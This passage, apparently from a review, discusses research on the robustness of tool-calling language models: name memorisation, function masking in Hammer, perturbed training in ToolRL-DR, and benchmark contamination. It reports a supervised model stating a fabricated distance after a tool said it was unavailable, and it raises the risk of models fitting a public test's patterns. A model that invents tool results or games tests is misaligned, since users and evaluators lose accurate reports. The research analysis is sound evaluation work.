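Lv and colleagues also claim that supervised models rely more on names the longer they train. Their detailed results don't support this. The drop when the old tool changed was between 31 and 34 points at every supervised checkpoint, and calls to the old tool became less frequent after step 200. It was the reinforcement-learning model whose drop grew steadily, from 6 points to 23. (The 200-step supervised checkpoint is also odd, since it scored 84.7% when requests were padded with irrelevant text, 19 points more than on normal items.)

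### Other changes in the same study

Reinforcement learning wasn't generally more robust than supervised training. When small talk surrounded the request, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 61.0% with reinforcement learning, but only from 82.3% to 75.2% with supervised training.

When a tool failed, the reinforcement-learning model's loss depended heavily on the error message. If the message named a substitute tool, that model lost 2 points on average and the supervised one lost 25. If the message included only the fact that the tool was unavailable, they lost 24 and 27 points. In one example, the distance tool returned an error with the message that it now required `mode=3`. The reinforcement-learning model repeated the call with the new value. The supervised model treated the new mode as changing which point was the main one, and looked up a phone number instead.

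Both trained models still beat the untrained one on most altered items. The harm is clearer where training made the model worse than the untrained one. One test swapped the tools' inputs and outputs, so that a tool for finding a name from a phone number instead found the phone number from a name. The untrained model scored 20.2% on this test, while the supervised model scored 13–17% at the first three checkpoints before recovering to 39.7%. Other tasks had become impossible because a necessary tool had failed. The untrained model refused 12.2% of these, and the supervised model refused at most 0.3%. In one of them, the supervised model reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres after the tool had returned a message that it was unavailable.

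The comparison doesn't show that the training method itself made the difference, because the supervised examples contained only successful calls, while the reinforcement-learning model received error codes when its own calls failed. Lv and colleagues' remedy suggests that exposure to failed calls matters a great deal. They kept supervised training but perturbed 30% of the examples, adding renamed tools, error messages that required a correction, and failures that required a refusal. For the ticket tool, the relative drop in the changed-function test shrank from 50.4% to 4.1%, and refusals of impossible tasks rose from 0.2% to 99.6%.

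The model mostly learned what the added examples covered. When trained with only the refusal examples, it refused 99.2% of the impossible tasks, but its performance still dropped 38.9% in the changed-function test. With only the renamed tools, it refused 2.1% of them. The study doesn't report how often the retrained model refuses tasks it could do, which matters because a model that refuses nearly every impossible task may also refuse possible ones. The effect of retraining on reversed tools is also unclear, because the "before" figures for that test match the study's results for a different test, which used tools for medical facilities.

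A model trained on only 12 tools sees the same names thousands of times and is likely to memorise them. Models trained on thousands of tools may rely on names much less. Lv and colleagues repeated part of the study with a real driving-distance service and found the same trends, so the failures aren't just a product of simulated results.

### Hiding the names during training

An earlier remedy prevents models from memorising names. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, noticed that some specialised models did well on one benchmark and poorly on another. For example, xLAM-7B scored 79.4% on BFCL but 57.5% on Nexus Raven. They suspected that such models had learned the naming conventions in their training data. When they replaced the tool and argument names in a test set with random strings, a small xLAM model's performance fell sharply, although the descriptions still contained all the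 necessary information.

Their method, function masking, makes the same replacement during training, changing the names of tools and arguments to random strings and updating the correct call to match. It also randomises default values and adds them to the argument descriptions. The names then carry no information, so the model has to read the descriptions.

The resulting model, Hammer, lost much less performance when the names in the test were random. Hammer-7B also scored 83.9% on BFCL, 4.5 points more than xLAM-7B. The BFCL comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because Lin and colleagues also added 7,500 examples in which no tool was suitable. They had found that as small models got better at making calls, the models got worse at detecting when no call was appropriate. This decline is another possible drawback of training on tidy data, in which there is always a right tool.

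Masking trains the model to rely on tool descriptions instead of names, but descriptions can also be misleading. A model trained this way might be more likely to choose a tool because a sentence in its description advertises it, though nobody seems to have tested this on Hammer.

### One 3B model, trained on clean or perturbed examples

The training experiment by Zhou and colleagues is a more direct test because it changes only the training data. They started with ToolRL, a public recipe for reinforcement learning on tool calls, which trains Qwen2.5-3B on 4,000 clean examples. Their version, ToolRL-DR, replaces these with perturbed ones. DR stands for domain randomisation, a robotics technique that trains a robot in many varied simulations so that the real world resembles one more variation.

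The perturbed examples covered 16 of AgentRobustBench's 22 perturbation types. Zhou and colleagues left out the six types of returned error, partly because a fixed set of examples can't easily include a failure that occurs during a run. They trained one model on perturbed examples only and another on an even mix of clean and perturbed examples, using the same code and settings as for the model trained on clean data. The table also includes the untrained model and a supervised one. Its three middle columns show drops in percentage points.

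| Training | Clean | Confusable tools | Misleading metadata | Returned errors | Accuracy after errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 | 37.1% |
| Supervised, clean | 59.8% | 18.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement, clean | 63.8% | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement, half perturbed | 65.8% | 15.2 | 36.4 | 23.2 | 42.6% |
| Reinforcement, all perturbed | 64.3% | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 | 41.2% |

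The clean scores of the three reinforcement-learning models are too close to tell apart, but the scores of those trained on perturbed examples drop clearly less when metadata is misleading or a tool returns an error. A clean benchmark would not have shown this benefit.

Different types of failure seem to have different causes. Misleading metadata lowered accuracy by about 45 points before any of this training and by about the same amount after either kind of clean training, so clean tool training neither caused that weakness nor fixed it.

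Training on clean data made models less robust to returned errors. The supervised model lost almost all its ability to recover, although its clean score barely changed. It passed 3.5% of items after a timeout, compared with 54.3% for the untrained model. Clean reinforcement learning did much less damage, but the drop in accuracy from clean runs to runs with errors still grew from 23.7 to 31.5 points. The drop also grew in the other two pairs Zhou and colleagues tested, from 20.5 to 37.9 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 17.4 to 29.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. In both pairs, clean accuracy rose by about 11 to 13 points while accuracy after errors fell slightly.

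Zhou and colleagues correctly say that reducing the drop from 31.5 to 23.1 points closed 27% of the gap without any training on returned errors. But the untrained model's drop was 23.7 points, so perturbed training mostly avoided a loss that clean training had caused. The model trained on perturbed examples had an absolute error-recovery rate about four points higher than the untrained model's.

### More retrying, not always better judgement

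Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying. Across the 1,194 error items, failures fell from 808 to 702. Failures without a second call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462. By these figures, the model made a second call in about 80% of cases, up from 68%, and 52% of those calls were correct, up from 47%.

The numbers fit the explanation but don't establish why practice with confusing tools and misleading metadata would make a model more persistent. Each kind of training also produced only one model, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

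More retrying isn't always better, either. About 43% of the gain on returned errors came from rate limits and rejected credentials, which an immediate retry probably won't fix.

Even after perturbed training, the model loses 33 points when metadata is misleading and 23 when calls return errors. The training made no difference to the drop from confusable tools, even though six of the 16 perturbation types in the training data involved them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a 3B model is too small to do better, but they didn't train a larger one. They suggest training on runs that include real error messages and rewarding the model for handling them well.

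### When the perturbed test becomes training data

If perturbed examples make good training data, developers have a reason to use them, and AgentRobustBench's test items and scoring program are public. An additional experiment shows how much it can help to train on the type of perturbation being tested. The model trained on clean data passed 18.8% of the metadata items, and a model trained on noisy text and confusable tools passed 23.0%. Including misleading metadata as well, in a training set of the same size, raised the score to 30.3%.

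None of these studies reports a developer doing this to climb a ranking, so that risk is an inference. A higher score after such training may also reflect a real improvement. But a model can learn the pattern of a test instead of the skill behind it. For example, a model that had learned to repeat its call after any error would score almost as well on AgentRobustBench's error tests as on clean items, even if it hadn't learned when a retry makes sense.

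Something like this may already have affected the metadata results. After training on perturbed examples, accuracy rose by 23 points on items where the wrong tool had a suffix like `_Budget` or `_Fast`, but by only 10 where the suffix was a neutral `_1`. The model may have learned to compare the advertised costs, or just to distrust those suffixes. Zhou and colleagues kept the training and test items separate, but different items can still follow the same template. Testing the model on suffixes it had never seen would help distinguish the two explanations.

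Evaluators therefore need variants that developers haven't seen. New names and wordings within a known type of variant can show whether a model has memorised particular items or templates. Types missing from the training data, like the returned errors in ToolRL-DR, test whether robustness carries over to new problems. If a model does much better on the published variants than on equally difficult new ones, it has probably fitted the published set.

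Outsiders can't check secret test items for faulty reference answers like those that audits found in tau-bench. An evaluator could keep each set of items private while it counts towards the ranking, then publish it once a new set has replaced it.
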